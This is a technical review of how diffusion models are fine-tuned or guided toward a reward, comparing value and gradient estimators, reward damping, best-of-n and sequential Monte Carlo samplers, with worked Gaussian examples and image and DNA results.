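DRaFT scores the finished image and backpropagates the reward through every denoising step. It does not use a posterior mean, but it needs a great deal of memory for a large model. DRaFT-K, the truncated version that the StitchVM experiments used, needs less memory because it backpropagates only through the last K steps.

With the noise held fixed, the gradient of r(x_0) with respect to x_t measures how a small change in x_t would affect the reward of a single rollout. The average of this gradient over rollouts from x_t equals the gradient of the current model's expected reward, which is the plain value under that model.

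### Multiplying the reward by the noise

Policy-gradient methods estimate the same quantity without differentiating the reward. The sampler draws x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t) + σ_t ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and continues to a finished image x_0. The update uses r(x_0)ε/σ_t in place of a gradient, which moves the mean in the direction of noise that led to a high reward.

Stein's identity explains why this works. Let F(x_{t−1}) be the expected final reward from x_{t−1} under the sampler that finishes the run, and let φ be the standard Gaussian density. Since εφ(ε) = −∇φ(ε), integrating by parts gives

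E[r(x_0) ε | x_t] = ∫ F(μ_θ + σ_t ε) ε φ(ε) dε = ∫ ∇_ε F(μ_θ + σ_t ε) φ(ε) dε = σ_t E[∇F(x_{t−1}) | x_t]

Dividing by σ_t leaves the average gradient of F at the next state. Only F has to be differentiable, and the random rollouts smooth it, so the reward itself can be non-differentiable, such as a docking program's score or a count of objects.

A single estimate is noisy. If the reward is around 10 and σ_t = 0.1, then r(x_0)ε/σ_t has a standard deviation of about 100 in each coordinate. Subtracting the average reward for the prompt removes much of this noise without changing the mean, because ε averages to zero.

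GRPO, which compares several images for each prompt, also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. This changes the target, since dividing the reward by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by it. A prompt whose images have similar rewards therefore gets a lower effective temperature than one whose rewards vary widely.

Policy-gradient estimates get noisier as σ_t shrinks, so they are least reliable near the end of denoising. Posterior-mean estimates are most biased at the start. Lee and colleagues show this tradeoff in a two-dimensional test where the correct answer is known.

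TempFlow-GRPO reduces the noise in the estimate by branching. It follows a deterministic path, adds random noise at one step to create six branches, and finishes each branch deterministically. Differences in reward within the group can then come only from the randomness added at that step. However, F is the reward at the end of a deterministic path, as with SQDF's consistency model, instead of an average over the denoising posterior.

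PPO and GRPO match the common loss only approximately. They multiply the reward by the ratio of new to old transition probabilities, and the proof replaces that ratio with its logarithm plus one. The error is usually small because implementations clip the ratio tightly, with thresholds as low as 10⁻⁴.

### Are full-rollout policy gradients unbiased?

Lee and colleagues state that full-rollout policy gradients are unbiased estimates of the value gradient. Their proof takes the expectation over paths from the optimal sampler p*, which training is meant to produce. It also defines the value as E*[r(x_0) | x_t], the expected reward under p*, without subtracting the KL penalties.

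The expected reward under the tilted model differs from the soft value. In the quadratic example with β = 1, the tilted model's posterior is N(4/3 + x_t/6, 1/3). At x_t = 0, the gradient of its expected reward is 2/9, while the gradient of the soft value is 2/3. So even with samples from p*, the estimate is on average a third of the correct shift.

In practice, the samples come from the current model q, and the estimate averages the gradient of E_q[r(x_0) | x_t]. At the start of fine-tuning, this gradient equals that of the plain value, which is 2 in the example and three times too large. It then falls as the model improves.

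It is possible to work out where this process stops. Suppose that the score shift has settled at ∇F_t/β, where F_t is the current model's expected reward. With memoryless noise and small steps, the shift moves each mean by σ_t²∇F/β. This raises the expected reward relative to a pretrained step:

F_t ≈ E_p[F_{t−1} | x_t] + σ_t²‖∇F_{t−1}‖²/β

The cumulant expansion gives a similar recursion for the soft value at any temperature β′:

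V_t ≈ E_p[V_{t−1} | x_t] + σ_t²‖∇V_{t−1}‖²/(2β′)

The two recursions are identical when β′ = β/2. A method that uses only the final reward and adds a separate KL penalty at each step therefore converges to the soft value for half the intended temperature. But it still divides the gradient by β, so it doesn't produce the tilted distribution at either temperature. In the quadratic example, the shift converges to 0.4 instead of 0.67.

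This happens because a separate penalty at each step doesn't account for how the current move affects later penalties. *Reward Score Matching* corrects this in an appendix by replacing r(x_0) with the reward minus β times the KL divergences over the remaining steps. The average is then the gradient of the penalised value that some critics learn, and at the optimum it equals ∇V_t. Lee and colleagues leave open how much this matters in practice.

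The quadratic example shows how much the choice can matter. The correct score shift is 0.67 throughout:

| Gradient estimate, with w_t = 1 | Shift at the start | Shift after training |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean from the pretrained model | 2 | 2 |
| Posterior mean from the current model | 2 | 0.5 |
| Full rollouts, final reward only | 2 | 0.4 |
| Full rollouts, reward minus remaining KL penalties | 2 | 0.67 |

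The second row differs from the first because the network's predictions change during training, settling at 1 + x_t/4. At x_t = 0 the reward then has slope 2, and multiplying by 1/4 gives 0.5, the shift that moves the prediction from 0 to 1. So the posterior-mean estimate can make a fine-tuned model too strong or too weak, depending on which network supplies the mean.

All of this assumes a positive β. DDPO, DRaFT and ReFL originally maximised only the reward. Kang and colleagues added KL penalties to DDPO and DRaFT for some of their comparisons. Without a penalty, there is no finite target shift, and the result depends on when training stops.

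### Adjoint Matching

Adjoint Matching, the method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, differentiates the finished image's reward and accounts for the later penalties. One training update works as follows:

1. Run the current model with random noise from x_T to x_0 and store the states.
2. Set λ_0 = ∇r(x_0), the reward gradient at the finished image.
3. Work back towards the noise, with D_t(x_t) as the KL divergence between the current and pretrained transitions at x_t:

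   λ_t = (∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t)ᵀ λ_{t−1} − β∇D_t(x_t)

4. Train the network so that its score shift at each x_t matches λ_t/β.

The backward recursion applies the chain rule to the reward minus the remaining penalties. The reward model scores only finished images, and minimizing the squared error averages the resulting gradients over many endings. This avoids the error that comes from scoring the posterior mean instead.

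For any current model, λ_t is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that model's penalised value, but it is an unbiased estimate of ∇V_t only when the model is optimal. The last row of the table shows this, with the shift starting at 2 and settling at the correct 0.67. The noise schedule must also be memoryless, because any other schedule gives the shift at the optimum the wrong coefficient.

The recursion needs a backward pass through the denoiser at every step, and estimates from single rollouts can vary a lot. The practical version uses a simplified recursion, called the lean adjoint, to reduce this variance.

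### Correction networks that learned almost nothing

VGG-Flow and residual ∇-DB each include a small network meant to learn the difference between the posterior-mean gradient and the true value gradient. If the network learned this difference exactly, both methods would be unbiased.

Lee and colleagues measured these networks and found that their outputs were negligible next to the reward gradient at every noise level, even though the Jensen gap was still present. The networks are trained mainly to output a correction of zero on clean images, and a network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies this.

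Removing the networks shortened training and left the tradeoff between reward and diversity about the same. The full version of VGG-Flow had a slightly better tradeoff between reward and distance from the pretrained model in one experiment, but it needed about twice the memory. Lee and colleagues also removed a backward loss from residual ∇-DB. This loss made training unstable when it had a substantial weight. Training on old rollouts didn't help that method either.

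### Redesigning four methods

If methods differ mainly in their estimators, better estimators should improve the methods. Lee and colleagues tested this on four existing methods using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium.

The first experiments used TempFlow-GRPO with an aesthetic reward on the 3.5 model. The original method uses six branches at every step, although its estimates are much noisier near the end of denoising. The redesigned version increased the number of branches from 4 at the noisiest step to 10 near the end, and skipped the last step because its estimates were still too noisy. It also changed the clipping to treat all steps alike. The reward rose faster than with the original method, at a similar KL divergence. Spreading the skipped step's branches evenly over the other steps also helped, but less.

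With GenEval as the reward, the team instead put all the branches in the first four steps, when the image's content takes shape. The score rose from 0.63 to 0.97, matching TempFlow-GRPO's reported score with an estimated fifth of the training compute.

The comparison of training time is rough because Lee and colleagues didn't rerun the baseline. They read its progress from a figure in the TempFlow-GRPO paper and estimated its running time from the time per step. The redesign also changed the clipping and the weights, so the reduction in training time doesn't come from the branches alone.

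The 0.97 isn't comparable with the GenEval scores of guidance methods either, because GenEval was the training reward here. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, but the scoring method was the same. On measures not used in training, CLIP's text-matching score rose from 0.289 to 0.316, while PickScore, a model of human preference, fell from 22.67 to 22.28.

PCPO, another policy-gradient method, normally uses one continuation at each of 50 steps. Using four branches at every tenth step, and none elsewhere, raised the HPSv2.1 preference score faster on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and gave a better tradeoff between that score and KL divergence.

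The remaining experiments modified two methods, VGG-Flow and residual ∇-DB. Both had mostly been tested on aesthetic rewards, which depend less on composition. Their performance dropped sharply with HPSv2.1 as the reward and GenEval's prompts. The modified versions use the reward gradient at the finished image and increase the weight at high noise. For VGG-Flow, the factor (1 − t)² becomes (1 − t)/2, which is five times as large at t = 0.9. With these changes, both methods improved much faster and stayed about as close to the pretrained model for a given reward as before.

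Changing the weights alone gave much smaller gains than changing the estimator as well. But the new estimator is biased, because it applies the finished image's gradient directly at x_t without propagating it back through the denoising steps. The experiments therefore support scoring finished images instead of posterior means, but they don't show that the updates approach ∇V_t. None of the redesigns prevents a model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

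### Methods outside the framework

Diffusion-DPO doesn't fit the common loss. It learns from a fixed set of image pairs in which people preferred one image to the other, so it has no rollouts to score and no explicit reward to differentiate.

DiffusionNFT fits only approximately. It generates images, adds fresh noise to them and trains the network's velocity v towards

v_old + (c/η)(v_fwd − v_old)

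where v_fwd = ε − x_0 is the velocity for that particular image, c is its normalised reward clipped to between −1 and 1, and η is a constant.

If the old model is accurate, v_old is the average of v_fwd over the denoising posterior. The average update is then proportional to the covariance between c and x_0, which is proportional to the gradient of E[c | x_t] by the covariance formula that Kim proves. So DiffusionNFT also follows the plain-value gradient of a clipped reward. But each round starts from the previous model, and the loss does not tie the result to the pretrained model at a fixed β.

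*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DAV, which alternates between searching for good samples and training the network to imitate them. The search proposes candidate next states, using gradient guidance if the reward is differentiable, and resamples them using the same approximate soft value as SQDF, γ^(t−1) r(x̂_0). Training then makes the selected transitions more likely. Their average is the pretrained mean plus a value-gradient correction, so the network learns the same kind of shift by imitation, without regressing on a gradient.

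DAV justifies its discount with a lower bound. It treats exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that a sample is optimal, and maximises

E_q[γ^(T−1) r(x_0)/β − Σ_t γ^(T−t) D_t(x_t)]

where q is the search distribution and D_t is its KL divergence from the current model at step t. For non-negative rewards, this never exceeds log E[exp(r/β)] under the current model. With negative rewards it can. If every image has a reward of −1, β = 1, γ = 0.5 and there are two steps, leaving the model unchanged gives −0.5, while the logarithm is −1.

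Each search starts from the current model, so the tilts accumulate. If every round were exact and undiscounted, k rounds would produce p(x_0) exp(k r(x_0)/β), which has a temperature of β/k. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a penalty for leaving the original pretrained model. The effect shows in the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an aesthetic reward:

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity (LPIPS) | ImageReward |
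|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search, no training) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAV reached the highest aesthetic score. DAV-KL scored about a point lower, but its images were more diverse and scored better on ImageReward, which neither version optimised. DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score with no loss of diversity, but it has to repeat its search for every image.

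## Estimator bias where the exact value is known

We can't tell from a high average reward whether guidance reached the tilted distribution, because a sampler that overshoots can score even higher. For Gaussian data with a quadratic reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the final distribution of both the exact sampler and the approximate one.

### Too far and too narrow

Let the clean data x_0 follow N(μ, σ²), let the reward be −(x_0 − a)², and let x = σ²/β be the strength of the tilt. Completing the square shows that tilting reduces the variance to σ²/(1 + 2x) and moves the mean a fraction 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way from μ to the reward's peak at a.

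The approximate sampler uses the weighted-gradient estimate with k posterior samples and memoryless noise. With one sample and very small steps, the random errors average out along the path. The output is again Gaussian, with variance σ² exp(−2x). Its mean moves by the fraction

√(πx) exp(−x) erfi(√x), where erfi(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᶻ exp(u²) du

In the table, a mean shift of 1 would put the mean exactly at the peak.

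| x | Variance/σ², exact | Variance/σ², one sample | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.00005 | 0.91 | 1.16 |

The two samplers nearly agree when the tilt is weak. The guided mean overshoots the peak when x is above 0.854. The overshoot is largest near x = 2.3 and slowly disappears as x increases further, while the variance keeps shrinking exponentially.

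The running example, with data from N(0, 2), a reward that peaks at 2 and β = 1, has x = 2. Guidance therefore produces N(2.56, 0.04) instead of N(1.6, 0.4). Its expected reward is −0.35, higher than the exact sampler's −0.56. But its KL divergence from the pretrained model is 3.15 instead of 1.04, so its alignment objective is −3.50, compared with −1.60 for the exact sampler. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, and it happens here with a perfect diffusion model and a reward with no flaws to exploit.

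### Where the exponential comes from

Let ψ be the squared correlation between the noisy state and the clean sample. With memoryless noise, ψ rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the end, and the posterior variance is σ²(1 − ψ). Let v be the guided variance divided by the pretrained variance at the same noise level. The proofs in the paper reduce to

- exact guidance: d log v = −2x dψ / (1 + 2x(1 − ψ))
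- one-sample guidance: d log v = −2x dψ

Approximate guidance is too strong at each state by a factor of 1 + 2s²/β, the denominator in the exact version. Integrating from ψ = 0 to 1 gives log v = −log(1 + 2x) for the exact sampler and log v = −2x for the approximate one, which match the two variances above. Errors at individual steps therefore multiply. At x = 2, guidance is at most five times too strong at any step, but the final variance is eleven times too small.

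Posterior-mean guidance, as in DPS at the theoretical strength, produces the same final distribution as one-sample guidance. A sample from a Gaussian posterior has the form m(x_t) + sε, where the spread s doesn't depend on x_t. The gradient of its reward is −2m′(x_t)(m(x_t) + sε − a). Averaging over ε removes the noise term and leaves −2m′(x_t)(m(x_t) − a), which is the gradient of r(x̂_0).

Scoring a realistic sample instead of an average one makes no difference here. This equivalence requires a Gaussian posterior and a reward with a linear gradient, so it may not hold for a neural reward model.

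Some methods instead score the endpoint of the deterministic path. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse one of them, flow map reward guidance, on the same problem. The sample mean moves by 1 − exp(−πσ/β), and the variance becomes σ² exp(−2πσ/β). At σ = β = 1, the mean moves by 0.96 and the variance falls to 0.002σ². The mean never passes the peak, but the samples are even more alike. Part of the difference comes from how the method weights its guidance over time, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the choice of endpoint.

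### How much do more samples help?

With k samples, the gradient gains a correction proportional to a weighted average of their noise terms, Σ w_i ε_i. The weights are positive and sum to one, so in any direction this average can't exceed the largest of k standard Gaussian draws, whose expected value is at most √(2 log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi use this to prove that k-sample and one-sample guidance, started from the same noise, end within C√(log k) of each other, where C does not depend on the number of dimensions.

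They conclude that removing the bias takes exponentially many samples. The theorem alone only limits how much k samples can change the output, and doesn't say how much change is needed. A lemma in the paper supplies the missing piece, because it shows that the error of one-sample guidance grows in proportion to the distance between the posterior mean and the target. Putting the two together, k samples can remove the whole error at a state only if

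√(2 log k) ≥ (2s²/β)/(1 + 2s²/β) · ‖m − a‖/s

For s² = β = 1, the right-hand side is two-thirds of the distance. In one dimension, at a distance of 2, this requires at least three samples, which fits the earlier result that ten samples bring the average gradient close to the exact one. The minimum rises to about 7,000 samples if ten coordinates are each 2 away from the target, and to more than 10³⁸ if a hundred are.

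The paper's two-dimensional test agrees with this condition. The data had a variance of 0.5 in each coordinate, the peak was 2.5 away and β was 1/3. Using more samples didn't help, and at pure noise the condition requires at least 34.

These figures are for removing the error completely, and fewer samples can remove part of it. An image reward may also depend on only a few directions in the latent space, which would make the effective dimension much smaller. Still, the figures suggest that with the 1 to 64 samples used in current image methods, guidance will often be closer to the plain value than to the soft value.

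### Reward damping

For Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, the overshoot at each noise level is a known factor, so the sampler can divide by it. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. It replaces the guidance strength 1/β with

1/(β + 2s_t²), where s_t² = σ² b_t²/(b_t² + a_t²σ²)

This is the same as raising the temperature by twice the posterior variance. Guidance starts weak, when the posterior is wide, and returns to full strength as the posterior narrows. In the running example at b_t² = 2, the posterior variance is 1, so damping divides the shift of 2 by 3 and gives the exact value, 2/3. Damping requires no extra samples or network calls.

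A weaker constant strength can't correct both the variance and the mean, though it can come close. At x = 1, raising β by a factor of 1.82 corrects the final variance, but the mean then moves by 0.77 instead of 0.67. At a stronger tilt of x = 10, matching the variance moves the mean by 1.23 instead of 0.95, past the peak again. The smaller error at x = 1 helps explain why tuning the strength by hand works reasonably well for mild guidance.

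Using less noise than the memoryless schedule brings back the initial value function bias, and even an exact value function then moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance. These errors partly offset those of one-sample guidance, but Dandapanthula and Boffi find that no practical noise schedule matches the tilted distribution.

For real data, they suggest treating σ as a setting to tune. The formula also assumes a particular curvature for the reward, and tuning σ can't always correct for a different one. A linear reward needs no damping when the posterior is Gaussian. If the reward curves upwards, as x_0² does, the exact guidance is stronger than the posterior-mean version, and damping makes the error worse. When the data vary more in some directions than in others, each direction needs its own damping factor.

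Damping restored much of the lost spread on two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures with unequal weights, tilted components and off-centre components. It only partly corrected the bias when the reward had two peaks.

### Choosing between two modes

Damping only reduces the strength of guidance, so it can't tell the sampler which of several modes, or separate clusters of data, to enter. Dandapanthula and Boffi isolate this problem with data split equally between Gaussians centred at μ and −μ. The reward is 0 for non-negative samples and −R for negative ones. They prove three results about how often the final sample is non-negative:

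- Under the tilted distribution, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)).
- Under weighted-gradient guidance with any finite number of posterior samples, it is 1/2.
- Taking the best of n independent guided samples makes it 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

Guidance fails here because the reward is flat except for a jump at zero. Every posterior sample has a reward gradient of zero, so their weighted average is zero and the sampler runs as if it had no reward. The exact soft value is smooth in x_t and has a nonzero gradient, because moving x_t changes the probability of ending on each side of the jump. Increasing k doesn't help because the average of the reward gradients doesn't equal the gradient of the average reward when the reward jumps.

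The theorem doesn't prove that guidance in general can't select modes. The mean-difference estimate would detect the better mode once its samples included both, and choosing among candidate steps would also work.

Smooth rewards are a less extreme case. Dandapanthula and Boffi argue that one-sample guidance still ignores distant modes, since a posterior sample usually stays in the mode nearest to x_t. But on average the method follows the gradient of the plain value, which includes the difference in reward between modes. A run with few steps may miss the rare samples that contribute this difference. Even the full average weights the modes by their rewards instead of by exp(r/β), so the pull towards the better mode is too weak when β is small. In the paper's test with a smooth bump as the reward, guidance sent more samples to the better mode, and best-of-n sent even more.

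Best-of-n has no temperature, so it gives the correct proportion only if someone chooses n to suit the reward. With R/β = 1, the tilted probability is 0.73. The best of two gives 0.75, but the best of four gives 0.94. The experiment used a reward step of 1 and β = 0.2, where the correct value is 0.993. One guided sample ended on the better side 50.2% of the time, the best of two 74.0%, the best of four 93.1% and the best of eight 99.6%. These rates are all close to the formula.

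A checkerboard test combines both problems. The data fill 18 squares in the plane, and the reward is a smooth bump near the centre. At β = 0.1, the exact tilted samples had a total variance of 0.46, compared with 1.93 for one-sample guidance and 1.40 for eight-sample guidance. This method makes samples too similar within one mode, but here it left them too spread out overall because many stayed in squares far from the bump. Adding both best-of-n and damping brought the samples much closer to the exact distribution.

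### The FLUX.1 tests

Dandapanthula and Boffi used image experiments to test whether these failures also appear in FLUX.1-dev, where the exact answer is unknown. They took posterior samples from a Diamond Map and applied guidance at five steps.

Most of the evidence is visual, with four images per setting. One reward measured brightness inside a circle at the top right, minus brightness elsewhere. Ordinary guidance raised this reward by removing the welder the prompt had asked for, while damped guidance kept him. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance turned an orange fox blue, while damped guidance changed only its sweater and the background. With ImageReward, ordinary guidance left out an archaeologist's brush and ignored a request for a split scene, but the damped versions kept both.

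These pictures fit the theory but are only a loose test of it. The Gaussian analysis is about errors in the gradient's size, which the sampler discarded by rescaling every gradient to length one. The strengths also differed between methods. Damped runs always started from a nominal strength of 100, ordinary runs used 100 for some prompts and 50 for others, and the eight-sample runs used 50.

The damping schedule was also almost constant over most of the denoising process. With a strength of 100 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives 33 at pure noise and only 37 at t = 0.2, so a constant strength of about 35 would have been nearly equivalent. The paper includes weaker constant baselines, at 50 or 30, but four images per setting are too few to separate the effect of a good schedule from that of weaker guidance.

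In the one experiment with numerical results, the prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model asked whether "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table shows the average probability the model assigned to "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
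| Guided, one sample | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guided, eight samples | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guided, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking too, but in the Gaussian problem the reward went up, so this looks more like guidance that failed. Damping did better than ordinary guidance, but its lead over no guidance is within the reported uncertainty, which is 0.074 for the unguided model. When the best of 16 images is kept, all four methods are nearly equal, and the best of 4 unguided images beats any single guided image. The result supports choosing among several starting points, but gives little support to guidance for this kind of reward.

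### A biased estimate can be closer

Lee and colleagues measured gradient errors directly on a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a simple reward, where the value gradient can be computed. They compared estimators at the same number of network calls, using root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random error.

The least biased estimator was often not the most accurate. A short lookahead, which denoises for a few steps and then scores the posterior mean, is biased. But it uses fewer network calls per sample than a full rollout and avoids the randomness of the remaining steps, so it could be more accurate when few network calls were available.

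Made-up numbers show how the tradeoff works. Suppose a full rollout takes 50 calls and has no bias, a short lookahead takes 5 calls and has a bias of 1, and each has a variance of 100 per sample. With 500 calls, the mean squared error is 100/10 = 10 for the rollouts and 1 + 100/100 = 2 for the lookaheads. With 50,000 calls, the errors are 0.1 and 1.01. They are equal at 4,500 calls.

At high noise, a lookahead of only one step was severely biased. Methods that differentiate the reward usually improved faster with more samples than methods that multiply the reward by noise. Subtracting the average reward reduced the error at no cost. Once an estimator used several branches, their arrangement mattered little. (The results for differentiated rewards use the full chain of derivatives through the rollout, which is usually impractical for a large image model.)

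This test favours biased estimators more than fine-tuning would, because it measures the error at one state with a fixed budget, so random errors can't cancel as they can over training. The test is closer to guidance, which uses each estimate once. Lee and colleagues report the errors only as curves, so the budget at which full rollouts become the most accurate on a real model is unclear.

### Error by noise level

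Jain and colleagues tested Tweedie's one-step prediction on a two-dimensional mixture with 100 noise levels. They compared each prediction with the clean sample corresponding to the noisy state. The predictions were fairly accurate at low noise levels and got steadily worse as noise increased. The team describes the predictions at the highest noise level as random.

Some of that error is unavoidable, because even the exact posterior mean is far from most of the clean samples that could have produced a very noisy state. But at pure noise, exact predictions would all equal the data mean instead of scattering at random. A likely cause is that Tweedie's formula multiplies any error in the learned score by b_t²/a_t, which becomes very large as the signal coefficient a_t approaches zero.

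A second test compared three estimates of the soft value itself with a reference estimated from 1,000 rollouts per state. The three were the reward of the one-step prediction, the reward after one deterministic rollout, and the tree's estimate. The first two had large errors that generally grew with noise. Running the deterministic sampler to the end therefore doesn't remove the large errors, even though the reward model then scores a finished sample.

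The tree had lower bias and variance, but its values drew on a search of a million model calls, while the other estimates take one call or one rollout per state. The test therefore shows what sharing rollouts can achieve, not which estimate is best for a fixed budget per state. The one-step and deterministic estimates always give the same value for a given state, so the variance that Jain and colleagues report for them must reflect differences between states or runs.

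### Sampled predictions for DNA

Posterior means are especially awkward for masked sequences, where the prediction is a table of letter probabilities. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using that table in a DNA model. The deterministic estimate passes the probabilities straight to the reward model, as SVDD-PM does. The sampled estimate draws complete sequences from the table, scores each one and averages the rewards. The reference value came from full runs of the denoising process.

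The error of the sampled estimate fell steadily as the number of sequences rose from 5 to 50. The deterministic estimate was much worse and stayed biased even in the last stages of denoising. On images, the error from using the posterior mean vanishes near the end. But a sequence model can still spread probability over several letters at a position until it fills that position, so the posterior mean can contain fractional letters, which the reward model was not trained on.

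If the reward were a sum of separate contributions from each letter, both estimates would have the correct average. The gap therefore comes from the reward network's nonlinear response to its input. Like D-DOIT, the sampled estimate is still biased because it draws each letter independently. Dou and colleagues expect this bias to matter more for natural language.

This test uses the expected reward as its reference, so it measures how well each method estimates the plain value. Drawing 50 sequences instead of 5 doesn't reduce the gap between the plain and soft values.

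A more accurate value estimate doesn't guarantee a usable gradient either. The same team found that differentiating through the denoiser was numerically unstable, amplifying some directions 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as others. Their method skips that derivative and adjusts the predicted letter scores directly, which gave higher rewards than guiding the masked sequence. It reached a predicted enhancer activity of 7.04 with one denoiser call and five reward calls per step, while SVDD reached 4.84 with 20 of each. The two methods also steer differently, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the better value estimate alone.

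### The estimators side by side

The table shows how well each estimator can perform in theory. Variance is how much repeated estimates at the same state differ, and the compute listed excludes any earlier training. The last column shows when each estimator is least reliable.

| Estimator | Quantity targeted | Source of bias | Variance | Cost per step | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Reward of the average clean sample | No exponential; averages before scoring | None | One denoiser call and one reward call | High noise |
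| One posterior sample, differentiated | Gradient of the plain value | No exponential | High | One posterior sample and a backward pass | High noise; flat rewards at any level |
| k posterior samples, weighted by exp(r/β) | Soft value or its gradient | Logarithm or ratio of averages | Falls with k; large at small β | k posterior samples | High noise |
| One deterministic endpoint | Reward of one possible ending | Ignores all other endings | None | One rollout or one flow-map call | High noise |
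| Fixed set of scored images | Soft value of the sampler that made them | Finite set; cruder sampler | Depends on the set | Distances to the stored images | Lower noise, once one image takes all the weight |
| Search tree | Soft value | Too few children per state | Falls as the tree grows | New rollouts, shared across states | High noise, while the tree is small |
| Critic trained on r | Plain value | No exponential; training error | None | One critic call | High noise |
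| Critic trained on exp(r/β) | Soft value | Training error, worst at small β | None | One critic call | High noise; states that training rarely visits |
| Policy gradient with full rollouts | Gradient of the current model's expected reward | Omits later KL penalties | Very high | One or more rollouts, during training | Low noise |
| Adjoint Matching | Gradient of the current model's penalised value | Current model not yet optimal | High for single rollouts | One rollout and its backward pass, during training | Near pure noise, where its noise schedule diverges |

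## How value errors become sampling errors

Every estimator in the last table is inaccurate at some noisy states, but these errors don't necessarily cause sampling errors. The weights in sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can correct for an inaccurate estimate V̂ of the soft value.

### Weights that cancel

SMC runs K samples, called particles, side by side:

1. Draw K starting noises and give each the weight exp(V̂_T(x_T)/β).
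2. Resample, which means drawing K particles with replacement in proportion to their weights.
3. Move each particle one step with the pretrained model and give it the weight exp((V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V̂_t(x_t))/β).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until x_0, using the true reward as V̂_0, and resample one last time.

Multiplying the weights along one path gives

exp(V̂_T(x_T)/β) · ∏ exp((V̂_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − V̂_t(x_t))/β) = exp(r(x_0)/β)

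The value estimates V̂ cancel, leaving only the reward, just as the exact values cancel for the optimal kernels. The optimal kernels need exact values to normalise each step, but the pretrained transitions used here are already normalised. As the number of particles K grows, their distribution therefore approaches p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β)/Z even if V̂ is wrong.

The last weight has to use the actual reward, and the product has to include the first weight. Without the first weight, the product is exp((r(x_0) − V̂_T(x_T))/β), which is the initial value function bias with V̂_T in place of V_T. Omitting it does little harm if V̂_T is nearly constant, as the posterior-mean estimate should be at pure noise.

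### What a bad estimate costs

In the bicycle example at β = 0.25, the h-function is 12 at state U and 770 at state W. If an estimate swaps these two values, the first resampling of 1,000 particles leaves about 996 at U and 4 at W.

The final weights correct for this only in expectation. A particle that goes from W to image C gets a weight of about 254, while one that goes from U to image B gets 0.07. The few particles from W carry 94% of the expected total weight, which is the correct share. But on average fewer than one of them per run ends at image C, so about 39% of runs contain no copy of the image that should make up 91% of the output.

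A constant estimate, which provides no look-ahead, would do better. It would give the sampler about 50 copies of image C before the final resampling, compared with about 236 with exact values. A misleading value estimate can therefore be worse than no look-ahead.

Resampling also reduces variety, even when the estimate is good. If all the weights are equal, drawing with replacement still drops about 37% of the particles each time. The copies that replace them can differ from their originals only through later noise, so K images from one run are not K independent samples, and resampling early can leave the whole batch with the same composition.

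### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler and FK steering

Particles can also move according to a distribution q other than the pretrained model p. Multiplying each particle's weight by p(x_{t−1} | x_t)/q(x_{t−1} | x_t) keeps the limit the same. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler (2023) applies this to combine SMC with gradient guidance. It uses the posterior-mean estimate as its value and guided steps as its moves, so the weights can correct the overshoot that guidance causes.

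In FK steering (2025), named after the Feynman–Kac formula, the weights are called potentials. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's usual value estimate as either the reward of the posterior mean or an average over posterior samples. The potential can be based on the change in this estimate, its highest value so far or its running sum.

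To sample from the target, the potentials along a path must multiply to exp(r(x_0)/β). The change-based potential always meets this condition, since it is the weight in step 3 above. The other two meet it only if the last potential divides out everything the earlier ones contributed. For example, if the highest estimate so far is 1 at each of five resamplings, the potentials multiply to exp(5/β), as if the temperature were β/5. Dividing out the earlier potentials at the end restores the target but can leave a few particles with nearly all the weight. Without this division, the method searches for high rewards rather than sampling from the target.

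A guarantee that sampling becomes exact as the number of particles grows may mean little with only four particles. In the StitchVM comparison, FK steering with four particles scored within 0.01 of best-of-4 on GenEval for all three image models. GenEval doesn't measure distance from the tilted distribution, but these scores give no sign that resampling during generation worked better than picking the best of four finished images.

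### Guidance without a correction

Most guidance and value-based decoding follows a single trajectory and has no weights. In the ideal case, each step draws exactly from the pretrained transition multiplied by exp(V̂_{t−1}/β), and the starting noise is reweighted by exp(V̂_T/β). Multiplying these steps together leaves the normalising constants behind:

p̂(path) ∝ p*(path) · exp(Σ_t B_t(x_t)/β)

where B_t(x_t) is the Bellman error, the amount by which V̂_t(x_t) exceeds what the soft Bellman recursion gives from V̂_{t−1}. Guidance therefore visits a path too often if the values along it are too high compared with the values one step later. An SMC sampler making the same moves would give them the weights exp(−B_t/β), which remove exactly this factor.

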